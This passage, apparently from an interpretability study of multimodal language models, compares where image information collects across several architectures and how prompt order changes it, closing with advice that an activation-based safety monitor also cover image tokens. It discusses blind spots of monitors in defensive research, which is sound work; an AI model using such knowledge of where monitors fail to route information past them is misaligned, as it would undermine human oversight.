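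The route probably won't recur in every new design either. Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small both take in raw patches without an encoder, but context changes the image tokens in Gemma and mainly the boundary tokens in Inkling-Small. The kind of image input therefore can't alone determine which tokens change. The two models also differ in size, and only Inkling-Small uses a mixture of experts. In NeoMME, tokens can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so a token at the end of an image is no better placed than the others to collect the image's content.

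Prompt order also matters. Gemma's standard layout puts text before the picture, so image tokens can use information from the question. A boundary token there could hold an answer to the question, whereas Chameleon's had to summarise the picture before the question appeared. Researchers should test the route with both orders and repeat the test whenever the model is tuned. A probe at one token is reasonable for studying a fixed model, but a safety monitor should also cover the image tokens.
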